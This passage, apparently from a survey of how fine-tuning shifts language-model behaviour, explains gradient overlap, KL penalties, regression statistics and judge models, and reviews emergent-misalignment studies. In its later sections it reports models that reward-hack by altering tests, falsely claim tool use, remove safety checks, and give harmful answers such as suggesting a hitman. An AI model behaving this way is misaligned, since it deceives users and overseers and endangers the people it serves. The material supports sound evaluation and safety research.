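When a boundary is unavailable, the useful question is how much a change affects each request. There is a simple formula for a single training step. Let L(z, θ) be the model's loss on an example z, a number that is smaller when the model gives the wanted answer a higher probability. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is a list with one entry per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Training on example u moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient:

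θ′ = θ − η∇L(u, θ)

The loss on some other example o then changes by approximately

L(o, θ′) − L(o, θ) ≈ −η ∇L(o, θ) · ∇L(u, θ)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If this gradient overlap is positive, the step also improves the other answer, and if it is negative, the step makes that answer worse. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the formula in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to estimate how much each training example had influenced a given prediction. In practice they add up the overlaps at a few saved points in training, which can make the estimate less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining models.

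A model with two weights can show how this works. Suppose it sets the cheerfulness of a reply using two features of the request: how much it concerns travel (x₁) and how much it asks for a verdict (x₂). The cheerfulness is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is ½(s − y)², where y is the right level. The weights start at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. A travel company trains the model on one request for a hotel description, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 and y = 1.

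The model currently gives s = 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. The gradient is (s − y) times the features, or (−0.6, −0.3). With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.26 and 0.43. The table shows how this single step changes the model's output on four requests.

| Request | Features | Wanted | Before | After | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe this hotel | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.400 | 0.475 | −0.045 | −0.042 |
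| Which beach is best? | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.600 | 0.690 | −0.036 | −0.032 |
| Is my chest pain serious? | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.400 | 0.430 | +0.012 | +0.012 |
| Convert five miles to kilometres | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.060 | 0.069 | +0.0005 | +0.0006 |

The question about chest pain has nothing to do with travel, but it shares the second weight with the hotel request, so the reply becomes more cheerful when it should become less cheerful. Even the unit conversion changes slightly. The effect would be exactly zero only if the overlap cancelled out, which is easy to arrange with two weights but very unlikely to happen by chance with billions.

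Gradient overlap is therefore measured as a number, while the shop's table recorded only yes or no. A tester can use that number to rank requests, but any cut-off will leave out some requests that the training step affected, and small effects can become large over thousands of steps.

A tester cannot always guess from the subject matter which other behaviours a change will affect. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and measured how one training step on a "4" changed its other predictions. The step made the network more likely to see a 4 in a picture of a 9 and had almost no effect on pictures of a 0, which fits how the digits look. But over the whole training run, the network also showed strong links between digits that look quite different, such as 6 and 7. The effect depends on how similar the examples'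 gradients are, and that varies with the model.

### Why an early measurement can mislead

The formula holds for one small step, with an error roughly proportional to η², but it can remain useful for longer. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested fine-tuning on 14 language tasks and found that it often behaves as though the gradients stay almost fixed throughout, provided the task is framed as filling in a missing word. Fine-tuning of this kind is a much milder change than teaching a model a new habit.

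In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, the insecure-code training that Betley and colleagues had used. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples, and measured how well the gradient of each aligned with the gradients of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then calculated how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral before the insecure-code training, and 0.604 and 0.865 after it. The connection was therefore weak or absent before training, when a tester would have wanted a warning. Reddy and colleagues used gradients from only the last four blocks of each network, so the earlier layers might have held a better signal.

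Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why overlap can appear later. Training is a path through the space of possible weights, and the path can bend. Take a fine-tuning loss with two weights,

L(a, b) = ½(a − 1)² − ½ab

and suppose that the model's refusals of harmful requests depend on b alone. Both weights start at zero. The gradient for b is −½a, which is zero at the start, so a check at that point would find no overlap with refusals at all. With η = 0.1, the first step moves a to 0.1 and leaves b alone. But now the gradient for b is −0.05, and over the next three steps b moves to 0.005, then 0.0145, then 0.028. The training never aimed at b, yet b moves faster at each step.

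Under their assumptions, the drift in sensitive directions grows with at least the square of the training time. Harm grows with the square of the drift, and so with at least the fourth power of the training time. Doubling a short training run could then multiply the harm by 16. Methods that steer updates away from sensitive directions would fail if they measured those directions only at the start of training.

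It is less clear how often this happens. The theorem covers early training and assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues confirmed in two small models that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not measure the bending, which would have taken too much computation. Their measure of how far an update lay in the sensitive directions separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones after full fine-tuning, but not after training with adapters.

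### Training for a narrow change

Fine-tuning could in principle change a network's behaviour only on medical questions, even if the network uses the same weights for every request. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that training on narrowly harmful data normally made their models harmful on many subjects. But when they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, a model could learn the harmful task without becoming generally misaligned.

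The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and the result is zero only if p and q are identical. If the old model says "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the new one says them with 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence from old to new is about 0.23. Training then minimises

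L_task + λ · D

where λ sets how heavily departures count.

Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood random disturbance better. A rough intuition is that "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". Ordinary training does not push the model to learn the exception, because the data contains no good advice about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the deeper cause as still contested.

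Adjusting the pace of training does not seem to produce the narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules for raising and lowering the size of the training steps (29, according to the conference abstract), hoping for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. None of the schedules produced one, but they tested only one model and one subject.

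A KL penalty can limit unintended changes, but it can also interfere with what the fine-tuning is meant to teach. Kaczér and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on harmful medical advice. The penalty cut the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 19.75 to 1.58 per cent. It also cut misaligned answers to medical questions, the behaviour that the data taught, from 51.73 to 35.77 per cent. They also trained the model to do arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached scores of 30 to 38 per cent on the three swapped versions, but with the penalty the scores were 0, 1 and 0 per cent. The penalty did not impair learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

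*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows the same trade-off as the penalty grows. In one experiment with a Qwen model, raising the penalty weight λ in stages to 5 reduced misaligned answers from 29.55 to 3.57 per cent, but accuracy on the intended task fell from 99.87 to 87.55 per cent. A more targeted penalty, corridor regularization, reduced misaligned answers to 6.45 per cent with no loss of accuracy. However, developers have to know which trait to target, and they don't know this when a side effect is unforeseen.

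Applying the penalty to prompts outside the task may help, since this leaves the model free to change on the task itself. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a limited amount of data on good behaviour. A KL penalty on this data did better than more sophisticated methods, but they still found a consistent trade-off with the model's abilities.

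They also concluded that mixing such data into the training set was not enough on its own. Kaczér and colleagues got better results from mixing, probably because they chose the added examples more carefully. They looked for answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did, and removed refusals, which had made the trained model's replies incoherent. Adding 5 per cent of this data reduced misaligned answers by 94.3 per cent on average across four subjects, and the model still learned the swapped arithmetic.

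Another of their methods, preventive steering, adds an internal signal for "evil" behaviour during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. It achieved a 96.6 per cent reduction. But when they combined it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model learned nothing, scoring 66 per cent at best, against 90.66 per cent without the steering. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

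### What a penalty on sampled prompts can guarantee

A low divergence measured on a prompt limits how much the model's answers to that prompt can have changed. If the divergence is δ, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any kind of answer has moved by at most √(δ/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a shift of at most ten percentage points, for example from 50 to nearly 60 per cent.

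Developers usually have only the average divergence over many prompts, which can be small even when behaviour changes greatly on a few of them. An average of 0.02 could mean no change on 999 out of 1,000 prompts and a divergence of 20 on the other, which is enough for a completely different answer.

The direction of the measurement matters too. If an answer that the old model gave once in a million times now appears once in 20, the divergence from old to new is only about 0.05, because the formula weights each answer by how often the old model gave it. The divergence from new to old is about 0.49, which makes it the better measure for detecting rare new behaviour.

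The choice of prompts is the most serious limit. If a tester draws 1,000 fresh prompts at random from a service's traffic and finds no change on any of them, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the fine-tuning has changed the response to fewer than about 0.3 per cent of requests. For a service with a million requests a day, that could still be about 3,000 requests daily. The prompts have to be fresh because training reduces the divergence on the prompts that the penalty uses, and the divergence may stay higher on others.

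The estimate also doesn't cover kinds of requests that were absent from the traffic. Springer and colleagues show that if the old model was ideal at a skill, the harm to that skill equals the average divergence on its own prompts. A small divergence on radiology reports therefore sets no limit on the harm to answers about divorce. In the medical advice experiment, Kaczér and colleagues measured the penalty only on the training data. It also protected general answers, though the formula didn't guarantee this.

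Any such measurement also applies only to the version of the weights that was tested. Kaczér and colleagues report that in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, the narrow misalignment became general after a little further training without the penalty.

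## What counts as a regression when answers vary and need judging

A tester who reruns every test still has to decide which results have become worse. For ordinary software this is usually easy. A test of the shop's `subtotal` function puts items costing £12 and £8 in the basket and passes if the output is £20. A single run is enough, except with flaky tests, because the specification defines the right answer and the program gives the same output every time.

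A language model meets none of these conditions. Given the same question about two days of chest pain 20 times, it might produce 19 answers that advise seeing a doctor and one that offers reassurance. No specification lists every acceptable answer, so each answer needs judging. A regression is therefore usually a rise in how often something goes wrong, which a tester has to estimate from a limited number of answers.

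### Test oracles for a model

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. Some requests, such as those for code, have a good one. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of models that write Python code. It ran each program on inputs with known results rather than comparing its text with a stored answer, because a model may write a different program each time and several can be correct. It also used standard tools to measure each program's speed and find faults such as missing imports. Fine-tuning on code in other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12 per cent.

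Where nobody knows the right answer, testers can use a partial oracle such as a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input is altered. For example, adding extra spaces to a film review should not change whether a model classes it as favourable. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) applied ten such rules to four versions of a text classifier, comparing each pair of versions only on examples that both had classified correctly. In one update, accuracy on the original texts rose from 46 to 73 per cent, but the share of cases that followed the rule about extra spaces fell from 69 to 45 per cent. Such rules detect only inconsistency, so a model that dismissed chest pain however the user described it would still pass.

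### Judge models

Most open-ended answers need a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. Commonly, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. The measured misalignment rate depends heavily on such choices. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Part of this range came from whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted as misaligned. A developer who changed judges between versions could report that misbehaviour had more than tripled when the model's behaviour had not changed.

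The judge's instructions can also bias it. Gupta and colleagues note that many studies of emergent misalignment include phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful" in the judge's prompt. Checking the judge against human raters helps, but cannot fix a badly designed test. One deception test had a reported 97.1 per cent agreement between the judge and human raters, yet Gupta and colleagues found that 18 per cent of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether the model was lying.

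A model used as a judge can also regress when it is updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one judging prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7 per cent of Llama 3's correct assessments wrong. Another prompt caused much higher losses in nearly all the model families tested. A tester should therefore keep the judge, its prompt and its cut-off fixed, and rescore both versions' answers if any of these has to change. This is the same precaution as Rothermel and Harrold's controlled regression testing.

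### What an average hides

Even with a perfect oracle, a rise in average accuracy can hide losses of the kind that Harmon and colleagues counted. If a tester asks two versions of a model the same 1,000 questions, accuracy can rise from 80 to 82 per cent even though the new version gets some questions wrong that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
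| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Suppose a new version of a model correctly answers 80 questions that the old version got wrong, but fails 60 that the old version got right. Those 60 are called negative flips. If most of them concerned drug doses, a hospital would be wrong to accept the update just because the average score had improved.

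Researchers divide the number of negative flips by different totals, so a published flip rate means little unless the reader knows which total was used. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on image classifiers, divided by all the items, which gives 6 per cent here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divided by the new version's errors, which gives 60 out of 180, or a third. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old version got right, which gives 7.5 per cent.

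Sheng and Lu studied real updates to open models with seven to nine billion weights. Five of these updates, each within a generation or to the next one, raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. But the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 HumanEval programming problems, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of those. In another test, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 changed the answer to "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" from the blue whale to the howler monkey.

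Sampling, like guessing, produces some flips by chance. If a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a tester takes one answer before an update and one after, the probability of a negative flip is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent, even if the update changed nothing. Sheng and Lu avoided this by having each model always pick its most probable next token, which made the answers repeatable. But many services sample their answers, and one repeatable answer cannot show how often users would get a wrong one. A simple check is to run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs. If there are 50, 60 flips after an update are weak evidence of harm.

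Asking both versions the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. If the tester had used a different 1,000 questions for each version, the standard error of the two-point rise (its typical error from chance) would be about 1.75 points. With the same questions it is 1.18, because hard questions are hard for both versions and much of that variation cancels out. A standard paired test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions whose result changed:

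(80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) ≈ 2.86

The p-value is about 0.09, so a difference at least this large would occur about 9 per cent of the time if breaks and fixes were equally likely. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the tester could not even conclude that accuracy had risen.

McNemar's test only compares the number of fixes with the number of breaks. If an update broke 80 questions and fixed 80, the test would show no difference, although 160 answers had changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore also measures churn, the share of questions that change in either direction, which is 14 per cent in the example above.

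### How many answers a test needs

If the true rate of bad answers is p, the probability that a tester finds none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So 300 answers with no bad ones show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

The same arithmetic gives the number of answers needed to see a rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 1,000 answers on average, the probability of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 18 per cent for 200 answers and reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000.

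Seeing the behaviour once does not prove a regression, since the old version may do it just as often. Suppose the rate doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. A tester would need about 23,500 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. At a million requests a day, the increase would produce 1,000 extra bad answers daily. Small test suites cannot reliably detect such changes unless the tester finds prompts that provoke the behaviour more often.

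These numbers assume independent answers, and repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about how a model treats other questions. If a tester collects 50 answers to each of eight questions, the total is 400, but the effective number is smaller:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike the results for the same question are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different questions) to 1 (always the same). With ρ = 0.3, the 400 answers are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to eight. If none of the answers then showed misbehaviour, the tester could conclude only that fewer than about 31 per cent of similar questions cause it. Treating the answers as 400 independent trials would give a limit of 0.75 per cent.

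Gupta and colleagues found that many studies of emergent misalignment use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Once each question has a few answers, adding questions is usually better than collecting more answers to the same ones.

### Testing many behaviours at once

The more behaviours a tester checks, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If nothing has changed and a tester runs 16 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent.

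The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent among the tests, so that each needs a p-value below about 0.003. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent, but it can miss real regressions. False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that the tester flags. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works as follows:

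1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position k with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below this limit, and flag every result up to that point.

Suppose the 16 p-values begin 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, the tester would flag six behaviours. Under false-discovery control, the limits for the first five positions are 0.0031, 0.0063, 0.0094, 0.0125 and 0.0156, so the tester would flag four. Under Bonferroni, the tester would flag only one. False-discovery control is usually the better choice for a developer screening an update, because a false alarm leads only to some further testing, while a missed regression reaches users.

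### Benign drift and the two-gate rule

With enough answers, almost any change becomes statistically significant, including changes too small to matter. Fine-tuning on harmless data also changes a model's measured behaviour, an effect known as benign drift. Gupta and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and their judge scored 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned. After training on crude but innocuous material about bodily waste, the figure was 4.52 per cent. If a developer trained the same model on suspect data and found a rate of 5 per cent, it would be hard to attribute that rate to anything specific to the data.

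*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in a benchmark for predicting misalignment before training. The benchmark covers 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned option, and a model answers every question 20 times. A failure mode counts as having emerged only if the change meets two criteria.

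Gate A is a paired significance test. For each question, the researchers subtract the old model's rate of misaligned choices from the new model's. They use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. The 4,000 answers enter the test as 200 averages, one per question, so answers to the same question are not counted as independent. But with 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

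Gate B therefore sets a minimum size for the change. Chen and colleagues fine-tune each model separately on six harmless sets of factual questions and answers, on subjects such as astronomy and music theory, and measure how far each failure mode moves. The average rise across all the questions must then exceed

τ = μ + Kσ

where μ is the average change after harmless training and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the six changes vary. They choose K separately for each model, so that the floor wrongly flags at most 5 per cent of cases on harmless datasets left out of the calculation.

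Suppose the six harmless runs raise a model's sycophancy by 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so with K = 3 the floor is about 1.5 points. A new dataset that raised sycophancy by 1.2 points might pass Gate A but would fail Gate B. A rise of 4 points would pass both if it was spread over enough questions.

The resulting labels are fairly stable. When Chen and colleagues simulated repeated testing, 2.2 per cent of all labels changed, as did 5.9 per cent of the positive ones. They do not correct for testing 16 failure modes, but the floor partly compensates. They estimate that the rule wrongly flags 0.76 per cent of cases on new harmless data. If the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 11 per cent, compared with 56 per cent from significance tests alone.

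The floor depends on what counts as harmless data. Factual questions about astronomy are about as harmless as training data can be, and a floor based on odd aesthetic preferences would probably be higher. On very stable models the floor is close to zero, so tiny changes still count. Of the positive results from datasets other than the harmless ones, 15 per cent were changes of less than one percentage point. The method also needs six extra fine-tuning runs for every model, which is a lot for a small team.

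The two-gate rule is better at showing that a dataset is unusually harmful than at showing that a model is safe to release. If every kind of fine-tuning made a model 3 points more sycophantic, the floor would be at least 3 points, and a new version with that increase would pass even though it flattered users more. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs a separate limit, based on how much harm is acceptable.

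### Measuring eight behaviours separately

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that applies many of these precautions to emergent misalignment. It measures eight behaviours:

- abusive content
- hostility to humans
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination, or stating invented facts
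- sycophancy

The researchers took 3,202 questions from existing tests, about 400 for each behaviour, and fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets. They compared each of the 104 resulting models with its original version, using ten answers per question and leaving out questions on the subjects of the training data.

For each behaviour, EMERGE reports the rise as a share of the largest rise possible:

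Δ = (r_new − r_old) / (1 − r_old)

A rise from 0 to 20 per cent gives a score of 0.2, while a rise from 60 to 80 per cent gives 0.5. The score can therefore make a modest change look large when the old rate was already high. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by 12.3 percentage points on average, giving a score of 0.425. The average score over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen's very low score may be partly due to the training method, because the adapters left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

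To measure benign drift, the researchers also trained each model on harmless answers, which for 12 of the datasets were answers to the same prompts. The average score was −0.023 with harmless answers and 0.233 with flawed ones. Harmless training reduced deception by 0.114, so a comparison with the original model alone would understate how much the flawed answers contributed to deception.

**Judges and cut-offs.** EMERGE uses two judges from different companies, and both ranked the eight models in the same order. Across 15 combinations of cut-offs, only neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Each model's average score also varied little, with a standard deviation of 3 to 12 per cent of its mean, except for the model with almost no change. This is much less variation than Gupta and colleagues found, probably partly because EMERGE averages over all the scores a judge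 might give, weighted by their probabilities. A single score is often a round number, so it may fall exactly on a cut-off.

Steady scores can still be wrong. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.80 between the two judges but about 0.60 between each judge and a human annotator, on a set of answers that over-represented difficult cases. For deception, the judges' agreement with the annotator was 0.44 and 0.36, based on only about 22 answers per behaviour. Deception was also the behaviour that changed most in nine of the 13 datasets, so the benchmark's largest effect depends on some of its least reliable judgments.

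The choice of questions affects which behaviour changes a test detects. Most earlier studies report a single misalignment rate, often from eight questions that Betley and colleagues devised. The EMERGE researchers put those questions to the same 104 models. The insecure-code and flawed-mathematics datasets both scored 0.00, but EMERGE found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination after training on the insecure code and 0.31 in deception after training on the flawed mathematics. The two methods ranked 21 per cent of dataset pairs in opposite orders.

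The single rate tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. For example, two models could both score 10 per cent while one deceived users and the other stereotyped them. A developer would need different tests and repairs for each.

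A model that has forgotten a fact may give the same false answer as one that has started to deceive. EMERGE therefore also tests science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and flags any model that loses more than five percentage points while its misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B lost an average of 6.7 points and had the highest misalignment score, so part of that score may reflect lost ability. Lost ability is a much weaker explanation for the results as a whole, because the models given flawed training and those given harmless training differed by only 1.5 points in ability. For the four behaviours that depend on a reference answer, flawed training raised the average misalignment score by 0.261, while harmless training lowered it by 0.023.

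The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, with a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions, so the intervals show how the results might vary with other questions but not with another training run. Some of the intervals also look unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B's hallucination score of 0.406 falls outside its own interval of 0.435 to 0.463. The large gap between Ministral and Qwen3.8 would probably remain after retraining, but a second run could easily change the order of the four models in the middle, which score between 0.197 and 0.236.

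## How far behaviour shifts after training on flawed data

Most research on the spread of bad behaviour uses deliberately flawed training data. Researchers then know the cause, and the effects are large enough to measure even with imperfect judges and short lists of questions. But most of these datasets are unlike anything a careful developer would use.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues began this line of research with 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that consisted only of code with a security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to alter the copy. The requests do not mention security, and no comment in the code reveals the flaw. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before training on this data, but afterwards it did so for more than 80 per cent of new requests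 of the same kind.

They then asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For example, when a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After the same training, GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models gave almost none. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result.

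Betley and colleagues also trained models on three other datasets to find out which feature of the data mattered. None produced similar misalignment.

| Training data | Explanation that the result rules out |
|---|---|
| Secure code | Any training on code has this effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user openly asks for it | The code alone is enough |
| Compliant answers to harmful requests (jailbreak training) | The model has only lost its refusals |

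The openly requested code is the most informative control. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, the code was the same in both datasets and only the requests differed, for instance by mentioning an educational purpose, so the vocabulary, length and quality of the answers cannot explain why the models behaved differently. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the answers imply, since it is helpful to give flawed code to someone who asked for it but malicious to slip it to someone who did not. A referee proposed the more modest explanation that the stated purpose is simply a strong cue that limits how far the training generalises. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a developer who screened only the answers could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

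### When the misalignment appears

If a model learned its task before it became misaligned, a developer could stop training in between. To test whether this order occurs, Betley and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and examined a saved version every ten steps. They sampled answers and also measured the probability that the model assigned to misaligned options, which can change before any misaligned answer appears in a sample.

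This probability changed quickly at first in models trained on either secure or insecure code. After about 40 steps, it kept rising in the models trained on insecure code and levelled off or fell in the others. By then the two groups already differed in how often they wrote insecure code, but the models trained on insecure code were still getting better at writing it. Betley and colleagues concluded that early stopping would not be a simple fix, because it would also interrupt their learning of the task.

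Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, disagree about how much a model still has to learn when misalignment begins. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and looked for the latest saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this version had learned at least 90 per cent of the task, and in the other two it had learned 75 and 87 per cent. How much remains to be learned may depend on the model and the training settings.

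Their criterion would also pass a version with a small increase in misalignment, because the increase may not reach statistical significance. The right stopping point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and to find it, a developer would have to run a broad behavioural test on every saved version.

Another possibility was that the safety training of commercial models makes them prone to the effect. To test this, Betley and colleagues trained a base model, which predicts text but has had no training as an assistant. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a half-written web application for it to complete. Base models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned completions, unlike those trained on secure code. The exact rate is not very informative, because some completions were both insecure code and misaligned, such as a web page that displays "join my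 cult". A referee also objected that this test was too similar to the training data.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training, so emergent misalignment does not require earlier safety training.

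### Bad advice, reward hacking and unlearning

The effect also occurs with data other than code. Wang and colleagues wrote datasets in eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Each dataset had 6,000 requests, and each request had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on the correct ones. Subtle errors, which a developer is less likely to notice, had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

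They also mixed good and bad answers to see how much of a dataset has to be flawed. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took 75 per cent. A large dataset with a few bad examples is probably below these levels. However, Wang and colleagues warn that deliberately planted data can alter a model's behaviour in much smaller proportions.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. The model learned only from scores on its own answers, so it could not have become misaligned by copying text from another misaligned model, a possible explanation for the earlier results.

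Other groups have found large differences between models. James Chua and colleagues trained models on subtly harmful advice. According to the misalignment rates in the *Peer Review File*, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers far more often than Qwen3-32B, an open model.

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Security advice | 14% | 51% |

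Even these figures should be read with caution, because Schreiber and Goldstein cite the same study for a rate of about 42 per cent in Qwen3-32B after training on medical data, perhaps from a different set of questions. They also cite it for a rate of zero in that model after training on insecure code, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4.1.

Edward Turner and colleagues created datasets of bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, which many later studies use. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent, and that the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. Haseeb and Tahir trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model on each of the three datasets in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They asked each trained model 168 questions from outside its training subject and collected eight answers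 per question. The misalignment rates were 26.8 per cent after training on medical advice, 34.5 per cent on financial advice and 27.3 per cent on sports advice. Bad advice can therefore make small models broadly misaligned, even though insecure code often has little effect on them.

Some harmful datasets contain no advice. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences. The continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions formatted like the training data. Training on numbers generated without the instruction had almost no effect.

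Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found emergent misalignment after removing a model's refusals in a specific area, such as cybersecurity (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*). This is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak control, where the effects of training a model to comply with harmful requests did not spread to harmless ones. The two studies removed refusals in different ways, so the method may matter. A developer who weakens refusals on one subject should not assume that the change will affect only that subject.

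Reward hacking is a more realistic cause, because it can happen without anyone adding bad data. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by altering the tests meant to check its code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a study that found emergent misalignment after reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training companies use for real products.

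Wang and colleagues got a more limited result. They studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to hack about 80 per cent of its programming tasks, and a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of such cheating. Both scored zero on the main misalignment test, but they were more likely than matched models to pretend they had used tools they could not access, and to remove safety checks when this helped them complete a task.

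### Flawed data with little or no spread

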